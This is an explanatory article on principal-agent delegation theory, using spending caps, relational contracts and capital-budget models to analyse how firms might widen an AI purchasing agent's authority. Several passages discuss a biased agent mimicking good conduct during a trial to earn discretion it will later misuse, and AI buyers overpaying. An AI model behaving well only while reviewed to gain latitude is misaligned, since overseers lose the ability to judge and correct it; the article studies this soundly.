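# Widening an agent's discretion as it builds a track record

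## What it means to give an agent more discretion over time

Delegation means handing a decision to someone better placed to make it. Economists call the one who hands over the decision the principal and the one who makes it on the principal's behalf the agent. When a head office lets a division manager choose investments, the head office is the principal and the manager is the agent. The agent's discretion is the set of choices it may make without asking for approval. Principals often give a new agent little discretion and widen it as the agent produces good results, much as a bank raises the credit limit of a customer who repays on time. Firms have begun to widen the discretion they give software in the same way.

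Economic theory offers two reasons to give an agent more discretion over time. The prospect of more freedom may motivate the agent to decide well now. Alternatively, the principal may learn from the results what kind of agent she has, and therefore how much she can safely delegate. These reasons depend on different facts, but they are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same written rule.

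An AI purchasing agent is a language model with instructions and tools that negotiates with suppliers and signs contracts. Such agents already close deals, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies still working out how much authority to give them. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, began letting companies give an agent a budget and buying rules. A firm might let its agent sign contracts on its own up to a spending cap, above which a manager must approve them.

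The agent has read the quotes and tested how much each supplier will concede, while the firm sees only the deal that the agent signed. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal in this position, who can verify the features of the chosen project but does not know which other projects were available. Purchasing software adds little to what the firm can see. 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, which reports on an interview with the head of Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents, gives the example of a company that can look up the $8,000 it spent on aluminium but not the 500 emails that may have led to that figure.

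The agent may also be biased, meaning that its choices differ from what the principal would want given the same information. This can happen without greed or bad intent. In the simulated consumer negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buyers sometimes paid more than the retail price, often when they had a large budget.

The firm has to judge the agent by its track record, meaning the outcomes of its past decisions that the firm can see, such as prices paid, goods delivered and the findings of any later review. The record won't show a cheaper offer that the agent passed over unless somebody looks for it.

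### One purchase under a cap

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) notes that economists often trace the theory of delegation to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis; he published the model in 1984. In the model, an agent observes a fact that determines the best decision, but the principal does not, and the agent's preferred decision differs from hers. She cannot pay the agent according to what it decides, so she can only fix a set of permitted decisions in advance and let the agent choose from it. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) frames the problem the same way. Ruling out payments needs some defending for human employees, but it is a natural assumption for an AI purchasing agent because it is unclear what a bonus would do.

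Suppose the right amount to spend on a purchase is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. The agent knows the right amount, but the firm knows only the range. Left alone, the agent always spends $20,000 too much. The firm's loss is the square of the error, so one big mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) solves this problem for any fixed bias.

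If the agent has full freedom, the firm overspends by $20,000 every time. Under full control, the firm ignores the agent and spends $50,000 every time, which is right on average but badly wrong for very small and very large needs. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $28,900. If the agent can instead spend freely up to $80,000, the firm still overspends by $20,000 when the need is below $60,000. Between $60,000 and $80,000, the cap reduces the overspending. Above $80,000, the firm spends too little, by at most $20,000. The typical error falls to about $17,100, which is lower than under full freedom or full control.

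The best cap is $80,000 because every purchase that hits the cap costs the same amount, and with squared losses the best single figure for a group of purchases is their average need. An $80,000 cap binds when the need is between $60,000 and $100,000, and those needs average $80,000. In general, if the range has length 1 and the bias is μ, the best cap is 1 − μ. The expected loss is then μ² − (4/3)μ³, compared with μ² under full freedom and 1/12 under full control. Once μ reaches one half, the agent's information no longer makes up for the overspending, and the firm should decide alone.

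| Agent's overspend | Best cap | Typical error, full freedom | Typical error, best cap | Typical error, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 | $28,900 |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $17,100 | $28,900 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $27,300 | $28,900 |
| $50,000 | no discretion | $50,000 | $28,900 | $28,900 |

The best cap on an agent's choices rises as the agent's bias shrinks. According to an earlier draft by Armstrong and Vickers (2008), Holmström proved a version of this for permission sets that form an unbroken range, and later writers named it the "ally principle". But Alonso and Matouschek found that when the best permission set has gaps, an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's may deserve less discretion.

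Even a perfectly set cap sometimes holds spending below what the firm wants. If the right amount is $90,000, the firm wants to spend that much and the agent wants to spend $110,000, but the cap limits the purchase to $80,000. Both would prefer a higher figure in such high-need cases. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) makes this point about the one-decision optimum in general. Any scheme that widens discretion is partly an attempt to reduce this loss.

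The cap also depends on commitment, the principal's ability to bind herself to a future rule even when she would rather break it. An agent that spends $70,000 has in effect revealed that the need was $50,000, and the firm would then like to cut the order. If the agent anticipates that cut, it stops revealing the need. Jain and Roy also analyze a firm that only takes the agent's advice and then decides for itself. With a bias of $20,000, the agent can credibly convey only whether the need is below or above $10,000, and the typical error rises to about $24,700.

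The most doubtful assumption is that the firm knows how often each level of need arises. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows nothing about these frequencies and judges each rule by its worst case. No fixed cap then improves on full freedom when the bias is at most half the range, or on full control when the bias is larger. Drawing the limits at random does improve on both. *Random Cap* (2026) also finds that a randomly drawn cap gives a better guarantee than any fixed one when the principal is unsure how needs are distributed. A firm buying in an unfamiliar market therefore has weaker grounds for choosing any particular cap, even if it knows its agent well.

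### Many purchases

When an agent makes a series of purchases rather than just one, the firm can base each new cap on the agent's earlier conduct. Companies have long done something similar with human managers. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) describes a headquarters that gives an empire-building division manager a spending account and replenishes it over time, so money the manager spends now is unavailable for the next project until the account refills.

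The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9 per purchase, a benefit one purchase from now counts for 90% of the same benefit today, and one ten purchases from now counts for about 35%. A party's continuation value at a given moment is the discounted gain it expects from the rest of the relationship, so an agent with a high continuation value under the firm's rules has something to lose.

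A person's δ reflects temperament and the chance of leaving the job, while software's δ depends partly on how it is configured. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts and separated the firm's real cost of delay from the patience prescribed in its agent's prompt. The prompted patience was the strongest single influence on how the two sides divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the explained variance in their design. This result concerns patience within one negotiation, so it does not show that the same model would give up anything today for a higher cap ten contracts later.

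### The same rule as reward and as inference

Suppose the firm raises the cap after ten good purchases in a row. A purchase counts as good if it passes a later review.

Suppose first that the firm already knows the agent will overspend whenever it benefits from doing so. The firm then learns nothing about the agent from ten good purchases, but the rule can still work because the agent may hold back to earn the higher cap. Let g be what the agent gains per purchase by overspending under the present cap, W what it gains per purchase once it has the higher cap and can spend as it likes, and δ its discount factor per purchase. Assume that the agent gains nothing while it holds back, that the review catches every overspend, and that a single overspend permanently rules out the higher cap. Overspending from the start is worth g/(1 − δ) to the agent, while holding back for ten purchases to get the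 higher cap is worth δ¹⁰W/(1 − δ). The agent therefore has reason to hold back only if δ¹⁰W is at least g.

The condition depends heavily on the agent's patience. At δ = 0.99, the higher cap must be worth about 1.1 times what the agent gives up on each purchase. The multiple rises to nearly 3 at δ = 0.9 and to 1,024 at δ = 0.5.

By the eleventh purchase, the firm has already benefited from the agent's restraint. The agent is as biased as before, so a firm considering only the next purchase would keep the old cap. Raising the cap rewards the agent's past restraint by letting it overspend in future, and a firm that cannot commit will be tempted to withhold that reward. If the agent's behaviour takes that temptation into account, the agent will not show restraint in the first place. The next section discusses how best to provide the reward.

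The example changes if agents differ in a lasting trait that the firm cannot see. Unbiased agents spend the right amount, and biased agents overspend by $40,000, whatever the firm promises. The firm thinks each type equally likely. Averaged over the two types, the arithmetic behind the table puts the best starting cap at about $72,000. If an imperfect review passes 95% of unbiased agents' purchases and 80% of biased agents' purchases, ten passes in a row raise the probability that the agent is unbiased from 50% to about 85%, and the best cap rises to about $84,000.

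The firm has not promised to raise the cap and does not need to, because it raises the cap when doing so benefits the firm. The same is true, more simply, in Jain and Roy's model, where information about the conflict of interest comes from an outside study that the agent cannot influence. The principal does no better by committing in advance to a cap for each possible finding than by choosing the best cap after seeing the finding, though she must still honour the cap she chooses. In that setting, the most valuable finding is that the conflict is large, since a cap already works well when the conflict is small. This suggests that a firm with the learning reason in mind should care at least as much about identifying an agent whose discretion it should withdraw as about confirming a good one.

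The two readings of the rule lead to different responses after a failure. If the eleventh purchase fails its review, a firm that uses the cap to reflect what it has learned about the agent lowers it from $84,000 to about $74,000. That is still above the starting cap, because the ten earlier passes still count as evidence. A firm that uses the cap as a reward may have to cut it much further. It may even have to cut the cap when it privately believes the failure was bad luck, because a penalty that it waives whenever it feels sure of the agent stops being a deterrent.

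Using discretion as a reward and using the record as evidence also require different checks before the firm adopts the rule. To use discretion as a reward, the firm needs an agent whose present choices respond to the prospect of future permissions. Software that handles each contract afresh, with no information about the scheme, can't respond to that prospect, however good the review. The firm must also be able to keep its word. To use the record as evidence, the firm needs neither of these conditions, but it must be uncertain about a lasting trait of the agent, and the better type must pass the review more often. The trait must also hold at the new cap. If AI buyers overpay mainly when their budgets are large, as the results in *The Automated but Risky Game* suggest, ten careful purchases under a small cap are weak evidence that the eleventh will be careful under a large one.

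It is also hard for a firm to get both benefits from one rule, because a reward strong enough to make the overspending type hold back also makes its first ten purchases look like those of the unbiased type. Economists call it mimicry when a bad type behaves well to gain discretion later. If both types behave identically during the trial, the firm gets ten good purchases but the agent is still equally likely to be either type, so the firm's best cap is still $72,000.

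## Discretion as a reward for good decisions

A principal can reward an agent with discretion in several ways. She could raise his cap after ten good purchases or after five, raise it a little after each one, or grant a month of freedom and then return to the old limit. In *Power Dynamics in Organizations*, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017) looked for the arrangement that serves the principal best. In their model, she knows the agent's bias from the start, so any discretion he gains is a reward for past choices.

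They find that the principal begins by trusting the agent, and he acts as she wants. Eventually she permanently either gives him complete freedom or takes away his discretion, and in both cases she does worse than at the start.

*The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014), an earlier draft of the article, uses a version of the model that is easier to put numbers on. The published article changes some of the assumptions but keeps the mechanism.

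### Three projects and one private fact

In the draft, the principal owns a firm and the agent is her employee. They interact over infinitely many periods. In each period, both first decide whether to take part, and if either stays out, both get nothing. If both take part, the principal either makes the decision herself or delegates it. When she decides herself, she picks a safe project that pays a to each of them. When she delegates, the agent can pick his favourite project, which pays B to him and b to her. He may also be able to pick her favourite, which pays B to her and b to him. The payoffs satisfy B > a > b > 0, so each prefers their own favourite project to the safe one, and the safe one to the other's favourite.

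The principal's project is available with probability p in each period, regardless of what happened before, and only the agent sees whether it is. When he chooses his own project, she cannot tell whether he passed hers over or it was unavailable. A firm that sees only the deal its software signed has a similar problem.

The principal cannot pay the agent for his choices. If they met only once, he would always choose his own project, and she would expect this and make the decision herself. Because they meet repeatedly, they can reach a relational contract, an understanding that each side keeps only because it values the future of the relationship.

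Suppose B = 10, a = 4, b = 1 and p = 1/2. The parties can run a period in four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens | Principal's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative delegation | The agent chooses her project whenever it is available, and his own otherwise | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Full freedom | The agent always chooses his own project | 1 | 10 |
| Control | The principal chooses the safe project | 4 | 4 |
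| Exit | Neither takes part | 0 | 0 |

The principal would like cooperative delegation to last forever, but with these payoffs it brings her 1 + 9p per period, which beats the safe project only if p is above one third. In the draft, the relationship always begins with cooperative delegation. That cannot be right here when p is below one third, because she would do better to make the decision herself from the start.

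### How much the agent needs to be promised

Let u be the agent's continuation value as a per-period average, so that u = 6 is worth as much to him as receiving 6 in every period from now on. The current period has weight 1 − δ in that average, and all later periods together have weight δ. Let u_h be his continuation value after he chooses her project and u_l the value after he chooses his own.

Suppose her project is available. Choosing it gives him b now and u_h afterwards, while choosing his own gives him B now and u_l afterwards. He chooses hers only if

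(1 − δ)b + δu_h ≥ (1 − δ)B + δu_l.

This is the incentive condition, which rearranges to u_h − u_l ≥ (1 − δ)(B − b)/δ. At δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1. The agent will give up 9 today only if he expects to be better off by at least 1 in every later period than if he had chosen the option he preferred.

The principal does best to keep this gap as narrow as the condition allows. A wider gap means larger swings in what she owes the agent, which push the relationship sooner towards outcomes that are very bad for her. The condition therefore holds with equality in her best arrangement.

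The updating rules follow from that equality. With probability p her project is available and the agent gets the left-hand side. With probability 1 − p it is missing, he has to take his own, and he gets the right-hand side. His value u at the start of the period is the average of the two, and since they are equal, each of them must equal u. Solving for the continuation values gives

u_h = (u − (1 − δ)b)/δ after he chooses her project, and

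u_l = (u − (1 − δ)B)/δ after he chooses his own.

The principal can update what she owes the agent from his choices alone, without using the probability p, although the best starting value depends on p.

The two rules can be read as describing a debt that carries interest. The principal owes the agent u. Each period he draws a payoff from what she owes, and the remainder is multiplied by 1/δ, so it grows by about 11% when δ = 0.9. The debt grows if he chooses her project, which gives him only 1, and shrinks if he chooses his own, which gives him 10.

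### Five good choices, or four bad ones

In this example, δ = 0.9 and the agent starts at u = 6. This starting value is illustrative; finding the optimal one would require computing the principal's best payoff for every value she might owe.

| Choices in a row | Agent's value if he always chooses her project | Agent's value if he always chooses his own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 6.56 | 5.56 |
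| 2 | 7.17 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 7.86 | 4.51 |
| 4 | 8.62 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 9.47 | discretion already lost |

The upper threshold is (1 − δ)b + δB, which equals 9.1. An agent at 9.1 who makes one more good choice rises to 10. This is the most he can be promised, because it means he gets his own favourite project in every period for ever. Above 9.1 the updating rule cannot be applied, because the next good choice would require a reward greater than 10.

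After five good choices the agent's value is 9.47, past the threshold. In the draft, the parties then draw lots between a value of 9.1 and a value of 10, with odds that keep the average at 9.47. The agent has about a 41% chance of getting 10, which gives him full freedom permanently. Otherwise he goes back to 9.1 and cooperative delegation continues. A good choice in the next period then gives him full freedom for certain. If he chooses his own project in that period, his value falls to 9.0, and a good choice after that takes him to about 9.89 and another lottery. The lottery is a mathematical convenience that lets the principal deliver a value no single arrangement would produce exactly.

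Li and colleagues prove only that the lower threshold lies between a and δa + (1 − δ)B, which is between 4 and 4.6 in this example. After choosing his own project three times, the agent has a value of 4.51 and may already face a lottery between permanent control and one more chance. If he gets the chance and chooses his own project again, his value falls to 4 or slightly below, and the principal stops delegating for good. If his value is just below 4, there is also a small chance, at most about 2.4% here, that the relationship ends altogether. The draft adds that the parties never end the relationship if p is below a certain level.

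### Why she waits, and why the outcome is permanent

A simpler scheme would give the agent one free period after each good choice and one period of control after each bad one. Both would leave the principal worse off, because she earns 1 in a free period and 4 in a period of control, compared with an average of 5.5 under cooperative delegation.

She can get the same motivation while giving up less if she waits. While a reward is still outstanding, she can threaten to cancel it without giving anything up. Likewise, she can promise to drop a punishment that she has not yet imposed. Li and colleagues conclude that she should put off rewards and punishments for as long as she can. Their contract therefore differs from a well-known class of models, begun by Edward Green and Robert Porter in 1984, in which the parties alternate between reward and punishment phases.

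The principal cannot delay the agent's rewards forever, because the value she has promised him grows as she delays. After enough good choices, she has promised him so much that only full and permanent freedom can provide it. If she ever again expected him to choose her project over his own, his value would fall below the promised 10, and she has no further reward to offer him for choosing hers.

Control lasts for a related reason. If the principal planned to trust the agent again after a period of control, she would do better to trust him first and delay the control, because the prospect of it could still influence his decisions. She therefore imposes control only after she has given him all the chances she was willing to give.

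In an interview with Kellogg Insight for *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power in an Organization* (2017), Powell recommends pushing rewards as far into the future as possible. That advice does not suit every kind of work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) studies an agent whose success ends the project and the benefits he gets from working on it. A more attractive future then gives him a reason to delay, so the principal makes the future less attractive by reducing his promised share of a breakthrough over time. The agent in Li and colleagues' model faces a new decision each period, and a good choice never ends his job. Software that buys supplies every week is in a similar position, but software used to find one supplier for a new factory may not be.

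### What makes the promise believable

Once the agent has full freedom, the principal earns 1 per period. The safe project would pay her 4, so she is tempted to take the decision back.

In the draft, if the principal breaks her promise, the agent leaves for good and both get nothing from then on. When δ = 0.9, breaking it gives her 4 once and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.4 per period, while keeping it is worth 1. In general, she keeps it if b is at least (1 − δ)a, which here requires δ to be at least 0.75, so a less patient principal could not credibly offer full freedom.

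The argument depends heavily on the agent's threat to leave if the firm breaks its word. But both parties would gain from reconciling after a breach, and if they expected to do so, the threat would no longer deter the firm. The argument also assumes that the agent can leave. Purchasing software cannot leave when its owner lowers a spending cap, so the firm would need some other reason to keep its word.

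### Bad luck, early luck and the cost of success

Under the best contract, the agent chooses his own project only when the principal's is unavailable. The principal knows this, but she still lowers his continuation value each time he does. If she didn't, he could choose his own project every time and claim that hers was unavailable.

Every agent punished in the model has therefore kept his side of the bargain. In the example, with p = 1/2, one agent in sixteen finds the principal's project missing in each of the first four periods and permanently loses his discretion. A manager who took over such a relationship might wrongly conclude from the file that the agent was untrustworthy, when the principal had never doubted him.

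The timing of bad luck also matters. Suppose two agents both start at 6 and behave perfectly over nine periods, with the principal's project available in five and missing in four. The first agent gets his five good periods at the beginning. He reaches 9.47, which gives him a 41% chance of permanent freedom. If he loses the lottery, he goes back to 9.1, and the four bad periods that follow bring him down to about 8.6, still well within reach of the top. The second agent gets the four bad periods first. The principal stops delegating to him before the five good ones arrive, so he gains nothing from them.

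Li and colleagues use this to explain why similar firms stay different. Two firms may start with identical owners, employees and prospects, and chance in the first few periods determines which one becomes centralized. The one that does worse may be unable to copy the other, because its employees believe they earned their authority and taking it away would break a promise.

The oddest implication is that the principal does worst when the agent succeeds. She earns 5.5 per period on average while he is working for his reward, but ends up with 4 if he fails and 1 if he succeeds. The agent's preferences have not changed. He held back because he wanted the freedom, and he stops holding back once he has it. The draft points out that trust therefore declines over time even when discretion increases, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. An outsider who saw that the principal had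 stopped checking an agent's choices would probably infer that she now trusted him, but in this model she has stopped expecting anything from him.

The principal still prefers this contract to permanent control because it yields a higher joint payoff. Cooperative delegation and full freedom each produce a joint payoff of 11 per period, while control produces 8 and exit produces nothing. Rewarding the agent therefore only shifts value from the principal to the agent, while punishment destroys some of it. If the agent starts at u = 6, the principal can expect 5 minus whatever the two lose to control and exit. A lower starting value would leave more for her but bring control closer, and the best starting value balances these two effects.

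### When a better option arrives that everyone can see

Kellogg Insight opens with a case that looks different from the earlier ones, in which the firm failed to use information that only the agent had. By the early 1990s the Sears mail-order catalogue was losing a great deal of money, and analysts had said for years that the company should put its resources into its shops. Sears kept the catalogue going. The division had once brought in a huge part of the company's revenue, and it had gained power every year until the leadership could no longer overrule it.

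Li and colleagues cite General Motors as another example. Analysts had long praised Toyota for designing cars that were easy to build, while GM's design group kept working on its own. The company made its designers report to engineering only after record losses of $4.5 billion in 1991 and $23.5 billion in 1992.

To account for cases like these, the draft adds a new project that may appear in any period with a fixed probability. Both parties can see it, and the principal can adopt it without the agent's help. She would adopt it at once if it were available from the start. If it appears after a long run of good choices by the agent, she may delay it or never adopt it, because adopting it would take back some of what she owes him. The published version proves that delay can happen when the new project is unlikely to appear and not too profitable. The proof that she may never adopt it also requires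 a sufficiently low δ.

A firm could run into the same trouble if it rewarded a purchasing manager for several good years by promising them the final say over packaging. If a much cheaper supplier then entered the market, the firm might have to either forgo a saving it knew about or break its word.

These histories fit the model, but they don't test it. A division can keep its authority because its managers lobby well, or because senior people believe the old business will recover. In 2014 Li and colleagues knew of no study that had followed how the allocation of control inside firms changes over time.

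### What changed in the published article

In the published model, the agent recommends a project and the principal decides whether to approve it. The principal always keeps formal authority, so giving the agent full freedom means approving every recommendation. The online appendix to *Power Dynamics in Organizations* derives the same two updating rules and upper threshold as the draft. As in the draft, the relationship begins with cooperative delegation and later settles permanently into a different arrangement.

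The main change is to the project that goes ahead when the principal withholds her trust. The published version replaces the draft's safe project, which pays a to each party, with a default project that pays nothing to either. The agent can also recommend the default, which makes possible what the article calls restricted empowerment, where he recommends the principal's project when it is available and the default otherwise, but never his own favourite. He needs no promises to do this, since he prefers the b he gets from her project to nothing.

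In the published version, failure can therefore be milder. After a poor run, an agent may lose the right to make choices that suit himself, while the principal keeps using the agent's knowledge. Full control is still possible, but it never happens if B/b is less than (1 − δp)/(1 − δ), which holds when the parties are patient and their conflict is modest.

The draft contains an extension close to this, in which the agent can choose the safe project himself. There the restriction is temporary. The agent can regain his freedom by making good choices, but too many safe choices lead to exit. The difference seems to come from his temptation to choose the safe project, which pays him 4 in the extension, while the principal's pays him 1. Even a restricted agent therefore needs a reason to choose hers, and the principal has to keep rewarding and punishing him. In the published version he has no such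 temptation, and the restricted arrangement can continue indefinitely without incentives. So the model does not support the general claim that demotion must be final.

The published version also changes which ending is worse for the principal. Its main proof assumes that b is greater than pB, so she earns more from an agent with full freedom than from a restricted one. Suppose B = 10, b = 6, p = 1/2 and δ = 0.9. She then averages 8 per period under cooperative delegation, 6 under full freedom and 5 under restricted empowerment. She is better off with the agent who succeeded, whereas in the draft she was better off with the one who failed. In both versions, her payoff falls from its starting level.

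The principal is also no longer tempted to break her promise. If she overrides an agent who has earned full freedom and imposes the default, she gets nothing, whereas approving his project would have given her b. So the draft no longer needs the condition that b be at least (1 − δ)a.

### If the principal could see the options, or pay

The draft compares its main result with two easier cases. In the first, the principal can see which projects are available to the agent. She delegates for as long as he chooses her project whenever he can, and leaves for good if he ever fails to. With the example's numbers, he gives up 9 today by choosing her project but preserves an average of 5.5 in every later period, so he has reason to comply if δ is at least about 0.62. He then always complies, so the arrangement never changes and nobody suffers for bad luck.

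In this comparison, the agent is as biased as in the main model and the principal still cannot pay him, but his discretion does not drift towards either extreme. It drifts in the main model because the principal cannot tell a betrayal from a missing opportunity, so she has to raise or lower his continuation value after every choice.

In the second case the options are hidden again, but the principal and agent can pay each other. In the example, the agent pays the principal 10 each period to take part, and she pays him a bonus of 9 whenever he chooses her project. He ends up with zero whichever project he chooses, so he is willing to choose hers, and the principal collects the full joint payoff of 11. If she is patient enough to keep paying the bonus, this arrangement never changes either.

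Few employees could pay for their jobs in this way, so Li and colleagues also consider the case where only the principal can pay. They find that the original contract, with no payments, is still optimal. The two favourite projects produce the same joint payoff, so raising the agent's payoff by 1 through future freedom lowers hers by exactly 1, as cash would. Unlike cash, promised freedom also moves him away from the low values at which she would have to punish him.

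That result depends on the equal joint payoffs. Freedom is a poor reward when the agent's favourite choices harm the principal much more than they benefit him. If the principal's project paid her 14 instead of 10, full freedom would lower her payoff by 13 and raise the agent's by 9, so she would lose about 1.44 for each unit he gained. Cash would then be the cheaper reward unless handing over a dollar cost her more than $1.44.

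A firm may find it easier to see the options available to purchasing software than those available to a human manager. It can have the software log every quote it receives, then compare the log with the deals signed. Each check leaves fewer purchases where the firm has to guess whether a better offer was available. The log would still omit suppliers that the software never asked for a quote.

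## When earned discretion has to shrink again

A firm that gives its purchasing agent more freedom can usually take it back the next day. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy start from this fact in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). In their model, a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so she can delegate only informally, by promising not to interfere. The promise is useful because a subordinate who expects approval works harder at finding projects. She keeps the promise only while the relationship is worth more to her than overruling the current decision.

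Suppose giving a subordinate informal authority is worth $2,000 a month more to his boss than deciding everything herself, and her monthly discount factor δ is 0.9. If she overrules him once, he never believes her again, and she loses $2,000 in every later month, which is worth $18,000 today. She will therefore veto any proposal that costs her more than that, so his real authority covers only proposals below that limit, whatever she told him.

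Her temptation also depends on what she knows. Suppose nine proposals in ten earn her $5,000 and the tenth loses her $30,000. If she cannot tell them apart, she expects to gain $1,500 from each and approves them all, but if she can, she sees the $30,000 loss coming and breaks her promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy point out that different information creates different temptations to renege. So a log of every quote helps a firm find bad deals, but a manager who reads it before approving a contract will find it harder to leave the purchasing software alone, even if the firm wants her to.

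### Keeping faith with later agents

In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a principal who hears an agent's recommendation and then makes the decision herself, with only a limited ability to commit in advance. In the repeated version of the model, one long-lived principal faces a series of short-lived agents, none of whom stays long enough to collect a reward. The principal keeps her word to one agent so that the next will still give her useful information.

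The earlier example of a single purchase, with its $20,000 bias and $80,000 cap, shows how patient the firm must be to leave the agent's orders alone. If an order under the cap reveals the true need and the firm cuts the order to match, it avoids a $20,000 error once. But if later agents then treat the firm as one that merely takes advice, its typical error rises permanently from about $17,100 to about $24,700. With squared losses, the firm will leave the order alone if its discount factor δ is at least about 0.56.

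Alonso and Matouschek find that when the bias is small, a cap is the best arrangement for any smooth distribution of needs. A principal with very little commitment power may do better to outsource the decision so that she can't override it. In the example, outsourcing leaves a $20,000 error on every purchase, which is worse than a credible cap but better than the $24,700 error from taking advice.

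### An agent who wants every purchase

These models explain when a principal can credibly leave a decision alone, but not how she could reward one long-serving agent for holding back. Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) study that problem in *Repeated delegation*, where the agent has lower standards than the principal and wants to adopt every project.

In each period of the model in *Repeated delegation*, the principal either freezes project adoption, which gives both parties zero, or lets the agent adopt or reject the one project that has arrived. The project is good with a fixed probability and bad otherwise. The principal gains from a good project and loses from a bad one.

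Suppose a firm's purchasing agent finds one possible purchase a month, always priced at $10,000. Four in ten are good purchases, worth $15,000 to the firm, and the rest are bad ones, worth $5,000. The firm therefore gains or loses $5,000 on each purchase it makes. The agent can tell good purchases from bad but cares only about what they are worth, not their price.

If the agent bought everything, the firm would lose $1,000 a month on average, so in a single month it would do better to freeze spending. If the agent made only good purchases, the firm would gain $2,000 a month. To get closer to that figure, the firm must reward the agent for turning down bad purchases, and the only reward it can offer is permission to make some bad purchases later.

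### The account, month by month

Lipnowski and Ramos show that the best equilibria can take the form of a spending account with two regimes, which they call a Dynamic Capital Budget. An equilibrium is best if no other would make one party better off without hurting the other. The payoffs in the example are enough to work out rules for such an account.

The firm opens the account with $30,000. Each purchase takes out $10,000, and whatever remains grows by one ninth before the next month. With δ = 0.9, this growth exactly offsets the agent's impatience. If the agent skips a bad purchase, the $10,000 it saves becomes $11,111 of spending room next month, which is worth as much to it as $10,000 of room today. The agent therefore gains nothing by making a bad purchase now, while a good purchase is still worth making. (A slightly higher rate would break the tie in the firm's favour.)

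| Month | Purchase on offer | Agent's choice | Opening balance | Balance carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Declines | $30,000 | $33,333 |
| 2 | Good | Buys | $33,333 | $25,926 |
| 3 | Bad | Declines | $25,926 | $28,807 |
| 4 | Bad | Declines | $28,807 | $32,007 |
| 5 | Good | Buys | $32,007 | $24,453 |
| 6 | Good | Buys | $24,453 | $16,058 |
| 7 | Good | Buys | $16,058 | $6,732 |

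The agent has made the right choice in all seven months, but its account no longer covers one purchase. The firm can hold a lottery over the remaining balance, with a 67% chance of topping the account up to $10,000 and a 33% chance of emptying it, which keeps the expected balance the same.

Once the account is empty, the second regime begins. The agent may still buy, but after each purchase the firm freezes spending for one month and, with a probability of about 43%, for a second. These freezes cost the agent $5,000 in present value, exactly what a bad purchase is worth to it, so the agent continues to buy only good ones. The firm averages about $1,333 a month instead of the ideal $2,000, because it misses the good purchases that turn up during a freeze.

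### Why the account has to run out

The account cannot grow without limit. At $100,000, the agent could buy something every month forever, because the $90,000 left after each purchase would grow back to $100,000. The principal in Li and colleagues' paper can offer such permanent freedom as a reward. Here, the firm can stop spending at any time, and it would, because that freedom would cost it $1,000 a month on average.

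The limit is below $80,000. An agent with an empty account expects $4,000 a month from the second regime, and each $10,000 in the account adds an average of $500 a month. With a balance of $80,000, the agent therefore expects $8,000 a month. Good purchases can supply at most $6,000 of this, so the other $2,000 must come from bad ones. Those bad purchases would cost the firm $2,000 a month, as much as it earns from the good ones. A higher balance would leave the firm worse off than a permanent freeze.

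A ceiling of $70,000 is low enough to be believable. The firm still expects to earn about $440 a month when the account is full, provided it settles any fraction of a purchase by lottery each month. At the ceiling, the agent gains nothing by saving, so it collects its reward for earlier restraint by buying whatever comes along, good or bad.

Under that ceiling, the best opening balance in whole purchases is $30,000, at which the firm averages about $1,680 a month. A smaller account would run out too soon, and a larger one would pay for too many bad purchases. The account tends to grow above $40,000 and shrink below it, because at $40,000 the growth just covers the average cost of the good purchases.

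A long enough run of good purchases will drain the account, however full it is. Eleven in a row would take it from $70,000 to less than the price of one purchase, and with unlimited time such a run is certain to happen. Starting from $30,000, the account lasts about 35 months on average. After that, the agent never regains a spending balance. The firm accepts the cost of bad purchases only in return for past restraint, and it has already rewarded all the past restraint of an agent whose account is empty.

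Lipnowski and Ramos connect this pattern to the life cycle of an organization, which earns less revenue as it matures but gets a higher yield on its investments. In the example, the agent buys less in the second regime but never makes a bad purchase. It could tell good purchases from bad ones all along, but an outsider might think its judgement had improved.

The weak point is that the second regime has to be final. If the firm opened a fresh $30,000 account, its average would rise from about $1,333 to $1,680 a month and the agent's from $4,000 to $5,500, so both would want to start again. But an agent that expected a fresh account would have no reason to protect the old one and would buy everything. The firm therefore has to stick to the punishment even when both sides would rather end it.

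### What makes permanent reward impossible

Lipnowski and Ramos contrast the agent's loss of autonomy with models in which the principal can commit and can delay the agent's rewards until late in the relationship. But commitment cannot fully explain the difference, because the principal in Li and colleagues' model cannot commit either, and she still rewards a successful agent with permanent freedom.

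The two examples also differ in what an agent who pleases himself forever is worth to the principal. In the numerical example in Li and colleagues' draft, the agent's favourite project yields her 1 per period, while ending the relationship yields nothing. In the purchasing example, an agent that buys everything costs the firm $1,000 a month, while a freeze costs nothing, so the firm is better off with no agent than with one that has full freedom.

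If six purchases in ten were good, the firm would gain $1,000 a month on average even from an agent that bought everything. It could then let the agent do so permanently without binding itself, even though it dislikes bad purchases. The dividing line in the example is five in ten, where the average purchase breaks even.

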